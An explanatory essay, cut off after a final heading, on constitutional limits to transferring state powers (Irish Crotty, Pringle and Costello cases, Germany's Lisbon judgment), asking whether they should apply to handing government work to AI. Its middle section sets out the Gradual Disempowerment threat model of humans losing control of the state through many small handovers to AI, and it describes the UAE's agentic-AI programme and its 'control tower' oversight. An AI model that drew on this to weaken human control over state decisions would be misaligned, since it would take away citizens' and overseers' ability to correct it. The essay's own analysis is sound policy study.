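# Constitutional limits on transferring state powers, and whether they should govern transfers to AI

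## State powers, who holds them, and why AI raises the question

Constitutional limits on transferring state powers determine when a government may give an outside body the right to make decisions that bind the state or its citizens. These limits vary by country. Denmark's constitution requires approval by five sixths of parliament or a referendum. Irish voters have decided on every major revision of the European treaties since their Supreme Court's Crotty ruling of 1987, and Germany's Constitutional Court held in its Lisbon judgment of 2009 that no transfer may affect a core of the constitution. Lawyers and judges developed these rules for international organisations, above all the European Union. Governments are now beginning to hand official work to AI systems, which nobody had in mind when drafting the rules.

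### Competence, sovereignty and delegation

A competence is a legal power to decide a given kind of matter, assigned to a particular public body or official. A municipal planning office may have the competence to grant building permits, but a divorce it granted would have no legal effect because it has no competence to grant divorces. Much of any constitution is a list of who holds which competence.

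The listed powers rest on sovereignty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sovereignty* defines as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to command, not just the ability to make people obey, and today it almost always comes from a body of law. Internal sovereignty means that nobody inside the borders outranks the holder, and external sovereignty means that outsiders may not interfere, which depends on other states recognising the claim. A state can be sovereign over some matters and not others. Many members of the European Union, for example, govern their own defence but not their own currency or trade policy. A state can therefore give up a power without ceasing to exist, and disputes in court are usually about how much it can give up and by what procedure.

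Delegation means letting another person or body exercise a power while the original holder keeps it and can take it back. A minister who lets a civil servant sign residence permits, for example, can give instructions, overrule a decision or withdraw the authorisation, and she answers to parliament for what the civil servant does. A transfer of powers gives a body outside the state's own constitutional organs the right to take decisions that bind the state or its citizens. The countries that adopted the euro transferred monetary policy to the European Central Bank, which sets their interest rates, and no national parliament can overrule it. The distinction is not always clear, because a transfer need not be permanent in law. The United Kingdom recovered the powers it had transferred to the European Union by leaving in 2020. But a member state cannot stay in the Union and reverse a single decision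 that it dislikes.

It is usually thought to matter which organ gives a power away because the people make the constitution, while organs such as parliament, government and the courts act under it. Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a clergyman who wrote pamphlets on the eve of the French Revolution, called the people's power to make a constitution "constituent" and the powers that a constitution creates "constituted". An organ holds constituted power on terms that it did not write. The English philosopher John Locke had already argued in his *Second Treatise* of 1689 that because the people delegate lawmaking power to the legislature, "they who have it cannot pass it over to others". The people gave the legislature power to make laws, not power to appoint new lawmakers.

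Read literally, Locke's rule would forbid a parliament from letting a ministry write safety regulations, which every modern parliament does. *Sovereignty* (Ford, 1998) notes a similar problem with older theories of sovereignty, which took supreme authority to be perpetual and indivisible. Critics find this hard to reconcile with how states and legal systems work. Many constitutions take a middle position. They let state organs use their powers freely, but require the people's approval or a much larger majority than usual to give some of those powers away.

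### How a transfer happens

Nearly all the transfers that courts have examined were made by treaty, so the stages of a treaty determine when a constitutional limit can apply. Diplomats negotiate a text, and a minister or head of government signs it. Signing normally commits the state to little more than not defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. Ratification is the formal act by which the state agrees to be bound, and for important treaties most constitutions require parliament's consent first. Whether the treaty then has effect in domestic law depends on the country. Dutch courts can apply many treaty provisions directly, whereas in Ireland a treaty changes no one's domestic rights until parliament passes a law.

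Most of the litigation happens between signature and ratification, because a court that wants to stop a transfer has to do so before the state ratifies the treaty. After that, international law binds the state even if its own constitution forbade it to ratify, with a narrow exception for manifest breaches of a fundamental rule about who may conclude treaties.

The European Union is an organisation of 27 states that have given common institutions the power to make law in fields such as trade, competition, farming and, for most of them, monetary policy. It accounts for most of the case law because its powers reach further into national life than those of other international bodies. A European regulation binds an importer or a farmer directly, whereas a United Nations resolution binds governments. The Union's Court of Justice has held since the 1960s that European law prevails over conflicting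 national law. Many decisions need only a qualified majority of governments, so a state can be bound by a rule it voted against. The Union has also grown through a series of treaty revisions since the 1980s. Every member state had to ratify each revision, which gave opponents a new opportunity to go to court.

### The argument about states

No comparable occasion arises when a ministry starts using an AI system. Someone signs a procurement contract, an office rewrites its procedures, and the work passes to the system. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether this is a transfer of power at all. The reason to ask is a line of thought about where very many such steps could lead a state.

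*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose influence over the state, the economy and culture through many small handovers to AI, with no single seizure of power. It claims that governments today serve their citizens tolerably well partly because of elections, but also, and perhaps more, because they depend on those citizens. Citizens pay the taxes, do the work and fill the army, and most of them obey the law without being forced to. Officials apply rules with some judgment, and soldiers and police officers can refuse an order. Even a totalitarian regime has to find people to staff its security services and keep them reasonably content.

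AI could remove this dependence in several ways at once. If AI systems produced much of a country's output, tax revenue would come from their owners and no longer mainly from workers, and the government would lose one reason to invest in its population. Automated surveillance and weapons would make a regime less reliant on the loyalty of its forces. AI systems that draft and interpret law could make it so intricate that citizens would need another AI system to read it.

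Governments would have strong reasons to accept the transfer of state powers to AI. A state that keeps relying on slower human decisions may fall behind rivals that do not. Software is cheaper than civil servants and can work around the clock. It also does not build a personal power base, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience, which appeals to any government, especially the worst ones.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In the milder one, public services may well improve and crime may fall. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is, and oversight bodies need AI to do their work. In the more severe outcome, the state tries to preserve itself with little regard for its population and treats human involvement as a source of delay or a security risk. They doubt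 that the economy or culture would correct these changes. For instance, if a government replaces lost wages with transfer payments, citizens come to depend on the state at a time when it no longer needs them.

The best evidence for this argument is an analogy with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to citizens they hardly need to tax. The analogy is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Norway has drawn large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still thoroughly democratic, which suggests that existing institutions can last long after the fiscal reason for them has weakened. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism and give reasons to take it seriously, but they do not estimate how fast people would lose influence, and they list the thresholds beyond which it could not be recovered as an open research question.

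Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift can continue while every individual AI system follows its instructions correctly. If they are right, engineers can't remove the danger just by achieving intent alignment, which means building systems that try to do what the people they serve want.

A second answer is that officials hold their powers without owning them. Suppose a statute empowers a minister to decide asylum claims, and she hands every decision to an AI system that follows her wishes perfectly. She holds the power on behalf of the people whose parliament passed the statute, and partly for the protection of claimants who had no vote in the matter. The system's obedience therefore has no bearing on whether she had any right to pass the decisions on. The arrangement also removes the officials who might have told her that an instruction was unlawful. Engineers could build the system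 to put the law above the minister, which would help with unlawful orders. But the system would then be interpreting the law and deciding the claims, and the people on whose behalf she held the power would have had no say in that.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, has gone further than most governments in announcing such a handover. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making", the state news agency WAM reported in *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026). Agentic AI systems, or AI agents, carry out a series of steps towards a goal with limited supervision. He added that the government would assess ministers and directors general on how well and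 how fast they adopted the technology. The government itself is therefore pushing officials to automate, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expected the pressure to come from competition.

Officials have so far put more modest systems into service. The first four agents, which The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) described in May, work in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. They mostly assist staff; the tax agent, for example, helps to verify data. In September the Cabinet unveiled a system that works much closer to the top of government, the Cabinet AI Advisor. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026), it consists of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, give ministers a final recommendation on each subject, and monitor the results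 of earlier decisions. Ministers still decide, but the arrangement is close to the milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where politicians keep the formal decision and take their advice from AI.

The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, along with FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. The target is still 50 per cent, but the wording is softer. The April announcement described autonomous decision-making, while WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) describes moving operations, services and procedures to "models supported by Agentic AI". Translation from Arabic may explain part of the difference, since The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) described the same strategy as one for "assistive AI". But two days later,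 when 17 partners joined the platform, The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) again described processes that run with little human intervention.

Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that 50 per cent was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas would be much harder. Depending on how the target's wording is interpreted, a government could meet it by transferring many decision-making powers to AI or none at all.

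The fullest official account of human control comes from Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, who spoke on a panel in Dubai in October. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports him saying that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and that humans and other AI systems continuously audit the logs. He said officials had reviewed all government services and found that about 70 per cent could tolerate some use of AI. The government was not considering AI for the other 30 per cent, where the risk of a mistake was too high. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) gives passport renewal as his example of a suitable task and reports that no agent may take a decision that could affect a person's livelihood.

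These are substantial safeguards if they work as he described them, but he was speaking on a panel, and it is not obvious where the red line runs. The National reported that Mira, the AI assistant through which people will deal with the government from March 2027, will at first concentrate on a few areas, including issuing and renewing work permits. Few official decisions affect a foreign worker's livelihood more directly. An official may make every permit decision while Mira only handles the paperwork, but then much depends on how closely the official reviews each case. Aben Pagar of Konexo, a consultant quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, thought that governance frameworks in the Gulf were often stronger as policy than in daily practice. Al Olama tied the red line to the present, when nobody knows the technology's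 true capabilities. As he presented it, the line is government policy, which the government can revise.

The Emirates are an unusual setting for a question about constitutional limits, because the highest authority there is a council of the seven rulers and voters have little formal power to lose. But little in the programme depends on that system of government. A parliamentary democracy could do much the same through a cabinet decision, a budget item and a series of contracts. In many countries this would not require a referendum or a supermajority (a required share of votes above one half), though the same government would often need one or the other before giving comparable powers to an international organisation. Should either also be required when public authority passes to AI systems in a form that is hard to undo?

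## Ireland's Crotty test for when a transfer needs a referendum

Ireland's constitution has no general rule on when a transfer of powers needs a referendum. But only a referendum can change its text, so the government must hold one before making a commitment the text does not allow. Disputes are therefore about what the text allows. The leading case began in 1986, when a private citizen tried to stop the government from ratifying the Single European Act, a treaty that mostly amended the treaties of the European Communities, the forerunners of the European Union. Title III, a separate part of the Act, turned informal cooperation on foreign policy among the twelve member states into binding obligations.

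### Who may sue

Raymond Crotty, a farmer turned economist, had campaigned against Irish membership of the European Communities. On Christmas Eve he obtained an injunction that delayed ratification of the treaty until the courts could hear his case (IACL-AIDC Blog, *The Crotty case and EU Treaty Referendums in Ireland*, 2023). He sought a declaration that the State could not become bound by the treaty. Barrington's High Court judgment in *Crotty v. An Taoiseach* (1987; the Taoiseach is Ireland's prime minister) lists the defendants as the fifteen members of the government, the State and the Attorney General.

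Crotty had suffered no injury of his own, which would normally have prevented him from bringing the case. Standing is the right to bring a particular case to court, and Irish courts usually grant it only to people whose own interests a law has harmed or threatens to harm. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Cahill v Sutton* in 1980, partly to keep out cranks and busybodies. Parliament had passed a statute in December 1986 to bring the amendments to the Community treaties into Irish law, but the statute was not yet in force and the State had not ratified the treaty. The High Court therefore held that Crotty had no standing to challenge the statute.

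The Supreme Court of Ireland (1987) held that Crotty did not have to show that the statute threatened him more than anyone else, because once in force it would affect every citizen. If the Court had required a special injury, probably nobody could have brought the case, since a loss of self-government affects all citizens alike. The Court also let him sue before the harm occurred.

### Amendments that the voters had already approved

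The first half of the Court's ruling, given on 9 April 1987, dealt with the amendments to the Community treaties. Irish voters had approved membership in 1972 by adding Article 29.4.3 to the constitution. Its first sentence allowed the State to join the three Communities, and its second protected any law or act "necessitated by the obligations of membership" from constitutional challenge. The government accepted that this protection did not apply, since nothing in the existing treaties obliged Ireland to ratify a new one. It therefore had to rely on the permission to join.

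Crotty's lawyers argued that the voters had approved the Communities as they stood in 1973, so any later amendment needed a referendum. The government replied that the voters had joined organisations that everybody expected to develop. The Court held that the voters' permission covered later amendments that did not change the "essential scope or objectives" of the Communities. It called Crotty's reading too narrow, but thought an open-ended power to agree to any amendment would be too broad.

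Crotty lost on every point under this test. He had objected that in six instances the Council, where the governments vote, would decide by qualified majority instead of unanimously. The Court accepted that letting the Council make law had reduced Irish sovereignty, which it described as "the unfettered right to decide: to say yes or no". But the voters had agreed to that reduction in 1972, and the original treaty provided for many decisions to move from unanimity to majority voting after a transitional period. A new lower court in Luxembourg took no significant further judicial power from Ireland, because its rulings could be appealed on points of law to the existing European court. The chapters on research, the environment and social policy fell within the original aims. Crotty also failed to show that new powers over services and workplace safety changed the character of the Communities.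 The Court warned, however, that governments could not necessarily abolish every remaining veto without going back to the voters.

The Court delivered this half of the ruling as a single judgment. The constitution at the time forbade the judges to disclose any dissent on the validity of a statute, so nobody outside the Court can know whether the decision was unanimous, though people often call it that.

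### A promise about how to use a power

Title III, by contrast, did not amend the Community treaties, so the 1972 permission did not cover it. The government proposed to ratify it with only a resolution of the Dáil, the lower house. Under Title III, Ireland would have to consult its partners before settling its position on any foreign policy question of general interest and take full account of their views. It would also have to avoid impeding a consensus as far as possible, though its partners could not outvote it.

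Three of the five judges held that the government could not ratify these provisions without a referendum. Judge Brian Walsh reasoned that the constitution gives the government full freedom to decide foreign policy, but not the power to give that freedom away. An Irish government could consult its partners and follow their advice every time without any court interfering, but it could not bind itself and all later governments by treaty to make decisions in a particular way. Under Article 6, all powers of government derive from the people, so only the people could agree to that restriction. Judge Anthony Hederman, whose vote decided the case, called the organs of state the "guardians" of their powers and not the "disposers" of them, as The Irish Times' *A quarter of a century of voter power* recalls. This is close to Locke's view that a legislature cannot pass on the lawmaking power it received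 from the people.

Judge Séamus Henchy reached the same result because he read the constitution as requiring the government to conduct foreign policy for the common good of the Irish people. Title III would instead make the common position of the member states the point of reference, with no exception for a state whose constitution required something else. Henchy conceded that no common position could be reached without Ireland's agreement. He saw no objection to a non-binding arrangement to consult, but he was troubled by a permanent legal obligation to take part in a process whose declared aim was a European foreign policy.

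The government had also argued that the courts should wait until parliament passed a law to give the treaty domestic effect. Walsh answered that this would be too late, because ratification would already have bound Ireland in international law. The other states had no duty to check whether the Irish government had followed Irish rules. In 1974 the Court had refused to review the Sunningdale communiqué, a statement by the Irish and British governments on Northern Ireland, because it treated the statement as a declaration of policy. By contrast, the Court could review a treaty awaiting ratification, and review at that stage would still be useful.

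Chief Justice Thomas Finlay dissented, and Judge Frank Griffin agreed with him. Finlay read Title III as "an obligation to listen and consult", which gave no other state the right to override an Irish decision. He thought a modern state that wants to cooperate on foreign policy has to offer more than vague promises, and that it would be odd to need a constitutional amendment each time. He also thought the majority had misjudged the courts' role. The constitution makes the government answer to the Dáil for its treaties, and in his view judges should step in only when government action threatens an individual's constitutional rights or clearly disregards the constitution. Crotty had presented no evidence of a threat to his rights. Griffin added that the member states had been cooperating in this way since 1970, so Title III mostly put an existing practice into legal form.

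The dissenters' reading of the text of Title III is more convincing. Nearly every obligation in it was a duty to consult, to make an effort or to take other states' positions into account, and it would have been hard to show that a government had breached it by consulting its partners and then doing as it pleased. The majority's best point is that a practice of consultation can lapse when a new government takes office, while a treaty obligation remains until the state finds a lawful way out of it. Finlay's reliance on the Dáil doesn't fully answer this, because a Dáil that approves a treaty also binds its successors.

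The Court upheld the amendments that let other states outvote Ireland, but not the foreign policy provisions, under which no state could outvote it. The Court asked whether the people had authorised the loss of power, not how large the loss would be. In 1972 they had authorised majority voting in an economic community but no restriction on foreign policy.

The Irish government called a referendum for 26 May 1987 (House of Lords Hansard, 1987). Voters approved a constitutional amendment that named the Single European Act and allowed the State to ratify it. Because the amendment covered only that treaty, the government faced the same problem when the member states agreed on the next one.

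### Exercising sovereignty or surrendering it

Almost every treaty restricts what a state may do later, and the majority in *Crotty* did not say clearly which restrictions counted as a surrender of sovereignty. If all of them did, Ireland would need a referendum even for a fisheries agreement. The Supreme Court began to narrow the ruling in 1990, in *McGimpsey v Ireland*. Two unionists from Northern Ireland had challenged the Anglo-Irish Agreement, which set up a conference where the Irish government could put forward its views on Northern Ireland. The Court upheld the agreement because the government remained free to decide what position to take there, though Title III of the Single European Act arguably left it much the same freedom.

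In 2012 the Court considered a more expensive treaty. Thomas Pringle, an independent member of the Dáil, tried to stop Ireland from ratifying the treaty that set up the European Stability Mechanism, a permanent fund to lend to euro countries in financial trouble. Highland Radio's *High Court finds in favour of Government in Thomas Pringle challenge* (2012) gave the size of the fund as €500 billion, which was its lending capacity. The member states promised €700 billion of capital to back the fund, of which they paid in €80 billion. Ireland's share of the promised capital was about €11.1 billion, with roughly €1.3 billion payable at the start, while the country was itself relying on emergency loans.

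Pringle argued that the treaty transferred sovereignty and therefore needed a referendum. The Court found no transfer requiring one, as The Journal's *Supreme Court rejects Thomas Pringle challenge against ESM treaty* reported on the day of the ruling, and it treated joining the fund as an exercise of sovereignty. The government had chosen a policy, the financial stability of the euro area, and had committed a fixed sum to it. The treaty set out the fund's purpose and capped Ireland's liability. Members could increase the promised capital only if all of them agreed and completed their national procedures. On this reasoning, a state uses its freedom to decide when it makes a large but defined promise, but surrenders that freedom when it agrees to let someone else determine its policy later, or to determine that policy itself only within a process it does not control.

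Six of the seven judges took this view. Denham (2012), in *Pringle v Government of Ireland (Ruling)*, lists Judge Adrian Hardiman as the only dissenter. A serious case supports his side. The members promised to pay their shares "irrevocably and unconditionally", and the fund's managers could call for further capital to cover losses without asking the Dáil. In an emergency, members holding 85 per cent of the votes could approve a loan. Ireland held about 1.6 per cent, so it might have to help finance a rescue it had opposed. Accepting these terms seems to give up the right to say no at least as much as accepting a duty to consult about foreign policy does.

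The majority could reply that the Irish government knew when it signed that its losses, though potentially enormous, could not exceed €11.1 billion, whereas nobody in 1987 could say where a common foreign policy would lead. This distinction is sensible and probably explains the two results better than the words "exercise" and "surrender" do. Awkwardly, though, it also means that a government can make a commitment of any size without a referendum if it specifies the commitment well enough, while a small, vague one may need a referendum.

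### Costello and the enforcement of awards

In November 2022 the Supreme Court stopped another ratification, although after *Pringle* the Crotty ruling might have seemed confined to open-ended political commitments. Patrick Costello, a Green Party member of the Dáil whose party was in government, had challenged CETA, the trade agreement between the European Union, its member states and Canada. He objected to its permanent tribunals, before which a Canadian investor could claim compensation from Ireland, for instance for expropriation or abusive treatment. Irish investors in Canada would have an equivalent right. Most of CETA's tariff provisions had applied provisionally since 2017, but the tribunal provisions had not.

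The power at stake this time was the administration of justice, which Article 34 of the constitution reserves to courts and judges established under it. The government had won in the High Court, which reasoned that the tribunals would apply international law and not Irish law. On appeal, the decisive point for the majority was that the tribunals' awards would be almost automatically enforceable in Ireland. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Supreme Court Blocks Ireland Ratifying CETA* (2023) quotes Judge Elizabeth Dunne as saying that this brought the awards "back from the international plane to the domestic legal system".

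Suppose Ireland bans a kind of mining and the Irish courts find the ban lawful. A Canadian company persuades a CETA tribunal that the ban amounts to expropriation, wins €200 million, and asks the High Court to order payment. Under Irish arbitration law as it stood in 2022, the High Court would have had almost no grounds to refuse, even if the award rested on a view of property rights that the Irish constitution rejects. An Irish court would thus put its authority behind a decision it could not examine. Without automatic enforcement, the award would be a debt in international law, which the government could pay, dispute or refuse at its diplomatic risk.

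By four votes to three, the Court held that Ireland could not ratify CETA as Irish law then stood. Two of the dissenters, Chief Justice Donal O'Donnell and Judge Ann Power, thought the enforceability of the tribunals' awards did not affect whether the tribunals trespassed on the exclusive domain of the Irish courts. Their view is reasonable, because a tribunal that decides whether a state has kept a promise to foreign investors does the same work whether or not a court later collects the money. But the majority's focus on enforcement fits *Crotty*'s recurring concern with whether an Irish organ still has a decision to make.

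The Court also held by six to one that parliament could fix the defect by amending the Arbitration Act 2010. Transnational Dispute Management's *Costello v The Government of Ireland* (2022) notes that Judge Gerard Hogan's judgment set out the necessary amendments, which would let the High Court refuse to enforce an award that conflicted with fundamental principles of Irish constitutional law or with European Union law. So *Costello* revived the limit without requiring a referendum, since the government could ratify if an Irish court made the final decision on whether an award took effect in Ireland.

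Judge Peter Charleton, who had been in the majority against ratification, was the only judge to reject the amendment letting the High Court refuse to enforce an award. In his view, as quoted in The Independent, the amendment contradicted CETA itself, because Ireland would be promising to honour awards while reserving the right not to enforce them. He thought it would need a protocol agreed with the other parties, and he doubted that one was possible. His objection has some force. The amendment protects Irish courts from having to enforce an unconstitutional award, but Ireland may still owe the money under international law.

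### What parliament has done since

The government published a bill in December 2025, and the foreign affairs committee of the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, agreed to waive the scrutiny that a bill normally receives before its introduction. Irish Legal News' *Government accused of rushing CETA bill* reported that opposition members sharply criticised the waiver. The president signed the *Arbitration (Amendment) Act 2026* on 17 June 2026. Under the Act, an investor can enforce a CETA award in Ireland only with the permission of the High Court, whose decision can be appealed only to the Supreme Court. An award "is not, and never was" enforceable if enforcing it would compromise the constitutional order of the State or the autonomy of the European Union's legal order. The words "never was" present this limit as what the law had always been, perhaps to avoid appearing to add an exception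 to the treaty.

The statute also covers a similar agreement with Chile, and the foreign minister can place others under the same enforcement rules by order. Either house can annul such an order within 21 sitting days, but neither has to approve it. By contrast, the Supreme Court examined one agreement for several months and divided four to three. The order does not ratify the agreement, however, and an agreement that costs public money still generally needs the Dáil's approval.

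The Act only removes an obstacle to ratifying CETA. The foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said in Government of Ireland's *Arbitration (Amendment) Bill signed into law* (2026) that she intended to ratify the agreement. Two days after the president signed the bill, Lynn Boylan, a Sinn Féin member of the European Parliament, and her assistant Sárán Fogarty went to court to stop ratification. The government told the High Court that it intended to give a day's notice before any ratification, according to The Irish Times' *Sinn Féin MEP Lynn Boylan's Canada-EU trade deal challenge to be heard* (2026).

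Three High Court judges began hearing the case on 27 October. The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing Sinn Féin MEP's challenge to EU-Canada free trade* (2026) reported that Boylan's lawyers focused on how to interpret certain provisions of CETA and on its treatment of investors, while the government argued that the Act had dealt with the Supreme Court's concerns. No judgment had been reported by late 2026. Even if the government wins, the tribunals will not start work until every member state has ratified CETA. Ten had not done so in December 2025, including France, Italy and Poland, according to Oireachtas' *Bill Digest of the Arbitration (Amendment) Bill 2025* (2025).

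### The test as a sequence of questions

No Irish court has set out the whole test in one place. Put together, the cases suggest that a judge would ask the following questions, roughly in this order:

1. Is the State about to bind itself? Courts do not review declarations of policy or informal cooperation, however far they go. They can review a treaty before ratification, at the request of an ordinary citizen if it affects everyone.
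2. Have the voters already authorised the commitment? They have if the constitution names the treaty, if existing obligations of European Union membership require the step, or if the step stays within the essential scope and objectives of what they approved. In that case no further referendum is needed.
3. If they have not, does the government keep the freedom to decide that the constitution gives it? A defined commitment, with a known purpose and limit, is normally an exercise of sovereignty. An open-ended obligation to let others shape future policy may be a surrender.
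4. Would an outside body's decisions take effect in Ireland in a field that the constitution reserves to an Irish organ, such as the administration of justice? If so, can an Irish organ refuse them that effect when they conflict with the constitution?
5. Can an ordinary statute repair the defect, as in *Costello*? If it can, parliament may pass one and the government may ratify. Otherwise the government needs a referendum.

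The test's first question limits its reach the most, because a government that starts using AI systems makes no formal promise to another state that a court could examine.

### Vagueness and cautious referendums

Critics of *Crotty* say that nobody can tell in advance what it requires, because neither "essential scope or objectives" nor the line between exercising sovereignty and surrendering it has a fixed meaning. The judges divided three to two in *Crotty* and four to three in *Costello*. Doyle's *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty* points out that all seven judges in *Costello* wrote judgments and that different majorities formed on each issue. Politicians also had trouble interpreting the ruling from the start. In February 1988, ten months after *Crotty*, a member of the Dáil asked the Taoiseach what it meant for other international treaties. He answered that it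 would not be appropriate to reach final conclusions while another case was pending (Oireachtas, *Single European Act*, 1988).

Because the test is uncertain, a government has reason to hold a referendum even when it may not need one. If it ratifies a treaty without one, any citizen can go to court, and a defeat there may delay the treaty for other countries too. Because of *Crotty*, the Single European Act came into force six months late, in 1987, for all twelve member states. The government was cautious in 2012, when it held a referendum on the European treaty on budget discipline after the Attorney General advised that "on balance" one was required. It held no referendum on the European Stability Mechanism and had to defend itself in *Pringle*. According to the Irish Times, some commentators complain more broadly that *Crotty* interferes needlessly with representative democracy by taking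 important economic and foreign policy decisions away from elected politicians.

One defence of the test's looseness is that a sharper rule would be worse. The Court considered two such rules in 1987. A referendum for every treaty amendment would have sent minor changes in European procedure to the voters. If no amendment needed a referendum, governments could have turned an economic community into a political union on the strength of a vote about trade and farming. Avoiding both outcomes required a standard that depends on judgment. Constitutional courts regularly apply terms this loose, and Irish governments have won cases despite the uncertainty, as in *McGimpsey* and *Pringle*.

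Defenders of the ruling also appeal to popular sovereignty, as the IACL-AIDC Blog does. If the powers of government belong to the people, a government that doubts whether it may give one away should ask them, as an agent unsure of his instructions should ask his client. An unnecessary referendum takes money and several weeks of campaigning, and the government can lose it, but an unauthorised transfer may bind the country for decades.

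This argument is persuasive for large and lasting commitments, but less so for a treaty that the State can leave at short notice. It also leaves the test vague, and referendums held out of caution tend to prolong that vagueness. Once voters have approved a treaty by name, no court has any reason to decide whether the government needed to ask them, so the next government still has to guess when a referendum is required.

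## Germany's unamendable core and the Lisbon judgment

Irish voters can authorise any transfer of powers by changing their constitution. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, puts some principles beyond amendment, so even a unanimous parliament could not approve certain transfers. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), usually called the Lisbon judgment, is the court's fullest account of where that limit lies for transfers to the European Union.

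### Three articles of the Basic Law

Article 23(1) lets the federation transfer sovereign powers to the European Union by statute, with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the governments of the German states (the Länder). The Union must respect democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights. A transfer that changes the content of the Basic Law needs the same two-thirds votes as a constitutional amendment and must stay within the limit on amendments in Article 79(3).

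Article 79(3), the eternity clause, rules out any amendment that affects the division of the country into Länder, their part in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 describes Germany as a democratic and social federal state in which all state authority comes from the people and is bound by law. The clause protects principles and leaves the details open, so parliament may change the electoral system but may not abolish elections. Schönberger explains in *Lisbon in Karlsruhe* that the framers wanted to prevent a repeat of 1933, when Hitler turned a democracy into a dictatorship while keeping up an appearance of legality.

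Under Article 146, the Basic Law ceases to apply on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. The article reflects Sieyès's distinction between constituent and constituted power. Parliament holds constituted power and can transfer individual competences, but only the people can replace the constitution that gave parliament its powers.

### A voter's right to a parliament with powers

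The Treaty of Lisbon kept much of a proposed European constitution that French and Dutch voters had rejected in 2005. Members of the Bundestag (the German parliament), the parliamentary group of the Left party and several individuals challenged the German statute approving the treaty. The individuals relied on Article 38(1), which on its face guarantees only free and equal elections to the Bundestag, although nobody had stopped them from voting.

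The court nevertheless let them sue. In paragraphs 174 and 175 it reasoned that people vote to influence how the state uses its authority, so an election would lose its meaning if the elected parliament had too few tasks and powers left. On this view, a voter loses part of her right to vote when the Bundestag loses too much of its power. The court had first accepted this argument in its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty. It heard the Lisbon case before ratification, as the Irish court had done in *Crotty*. The Irish judges had to relax the rule that a plaintiff must show a personal injury, but the German judges did not, because they found a personal right that every voter holds.

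Voters can use this right only to defend the principle of democracy. The court did not hear complaints about the separation of powers, because the complainants had not shown how the separation of powers was connected to that principle. In paragraph 206 it also rejected the Left group's claim that the treaty transferred too many democratic decisions, since the principle of democracy is not a right belonging to the Bundestag. A single voter could therefore bring this complaint about parliament's lost powers, but a group of parliamentarians could not.

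Grimm (2009), in *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State*, points out that the whole argument depends on reading the right to vote as a right to elect a body that can make real choices. It is hard to see how a treaty could violate a right only to take part in elections. The court's reading is sensible, because a constitution that guaranteed elections to a parliament without powers would guarantee very little.

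The court was less convincing when it added, in paragraph 179, that voters could also sue over a loss of German statehood because Article 146 reserves that decision to them. Halberstam and Möllers call this conceptually absurd in *The German Constitutional Court says “Ja zu Deutschland!”*. The court itself described the people's right to adopt a constitution as "pre-constitutional", and it is odd to enforce such a right in a court that the constitution created.

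### Why the Union may not set its own powers

Kompetenz-Kompetenz is a body's power to decide the extent of its own powers. The Union does not have it because, under the principle of conferral, the Union may act only where the member states have given it competence. In paragraph 231 the court called the member states the "masters of the Treaties" and described the Union's authority as derived from theirs. In paragraph 233 it held that German state organs may not give the Union Kompetenz-Kompetenz, and that every further step of integration must be limited in scope and in principle revocable. Revocability includes a right to leave the Union.

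The main reason is accountability. The court held in paragraph 236 that where citizens do not decide a matter themselves, a decision is democratic only if parliament can answer to them for it. Suppose the Bundestag approves a treaty that lets an international body regulate toy safety. Voters who dislike the result can blame the members who approved it. If the body later extends its own powers to schools, nobody in the Bundestag voted for that, and voters have nobody at home to hold responsible. The court therefore also forbade blanket authorisations, which would have much the same effect without formally granting Kompetenz-Kompetenz.

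In paragraph 237 the judges accepted that a treaty would not settle everything in advance, and that the Union's institutions would develop a will of their own and interpret their powers so as to make them effective. In paragraph 238 they worried about institutions that hold vaguely defined powers, extend them through interpretation and answer to no outside court. Such institutions could eventually control their own legal foundations without any government having agreed to it. For treaty provisions close to the constitutional limit, the court required domestic safeguards, based on parliament's "integration responsibility", a continuing duty to approve and monitor later extensions of the Union's powers. The German statute on parliament's role did not go far enough, so the government could not complete ratification until a better one was in force.

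Halberstam and Möllers reject most of the judgment but concede that the court had a real concern about one provision. The Lisbon Treaty widened a "flexibility clause" that lets the Union act where the treaties give it no specific power, and they agree that the wider clause threatened to leave the Union's competences open-ended. They find the court's worries about provisions that only replace unanimity with majority voting much less convincing, since everybody knows in advance what majority voting involves.

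In paragraph 228, the court also held that German state organs may not take the country into a European federal state, a step nobody had proposed, because that would transfer sovereignty irrevocably to a new holder. Only a direct decision by the German people could authorize this. Schönberger calls the ruling an unprecedented seizure of power by the court, which had left the question open in 1993 and did not need to answer it in 2009. Grimm agrees that such a large step requires the people's explicit consent, but he thinks parliament could provide for a referendum by amending the Basic Law, without a new constitution. He also doubts that the eternity clause clearly forbids joining a fully democratic European state.

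### The fields that must stay open to national politics

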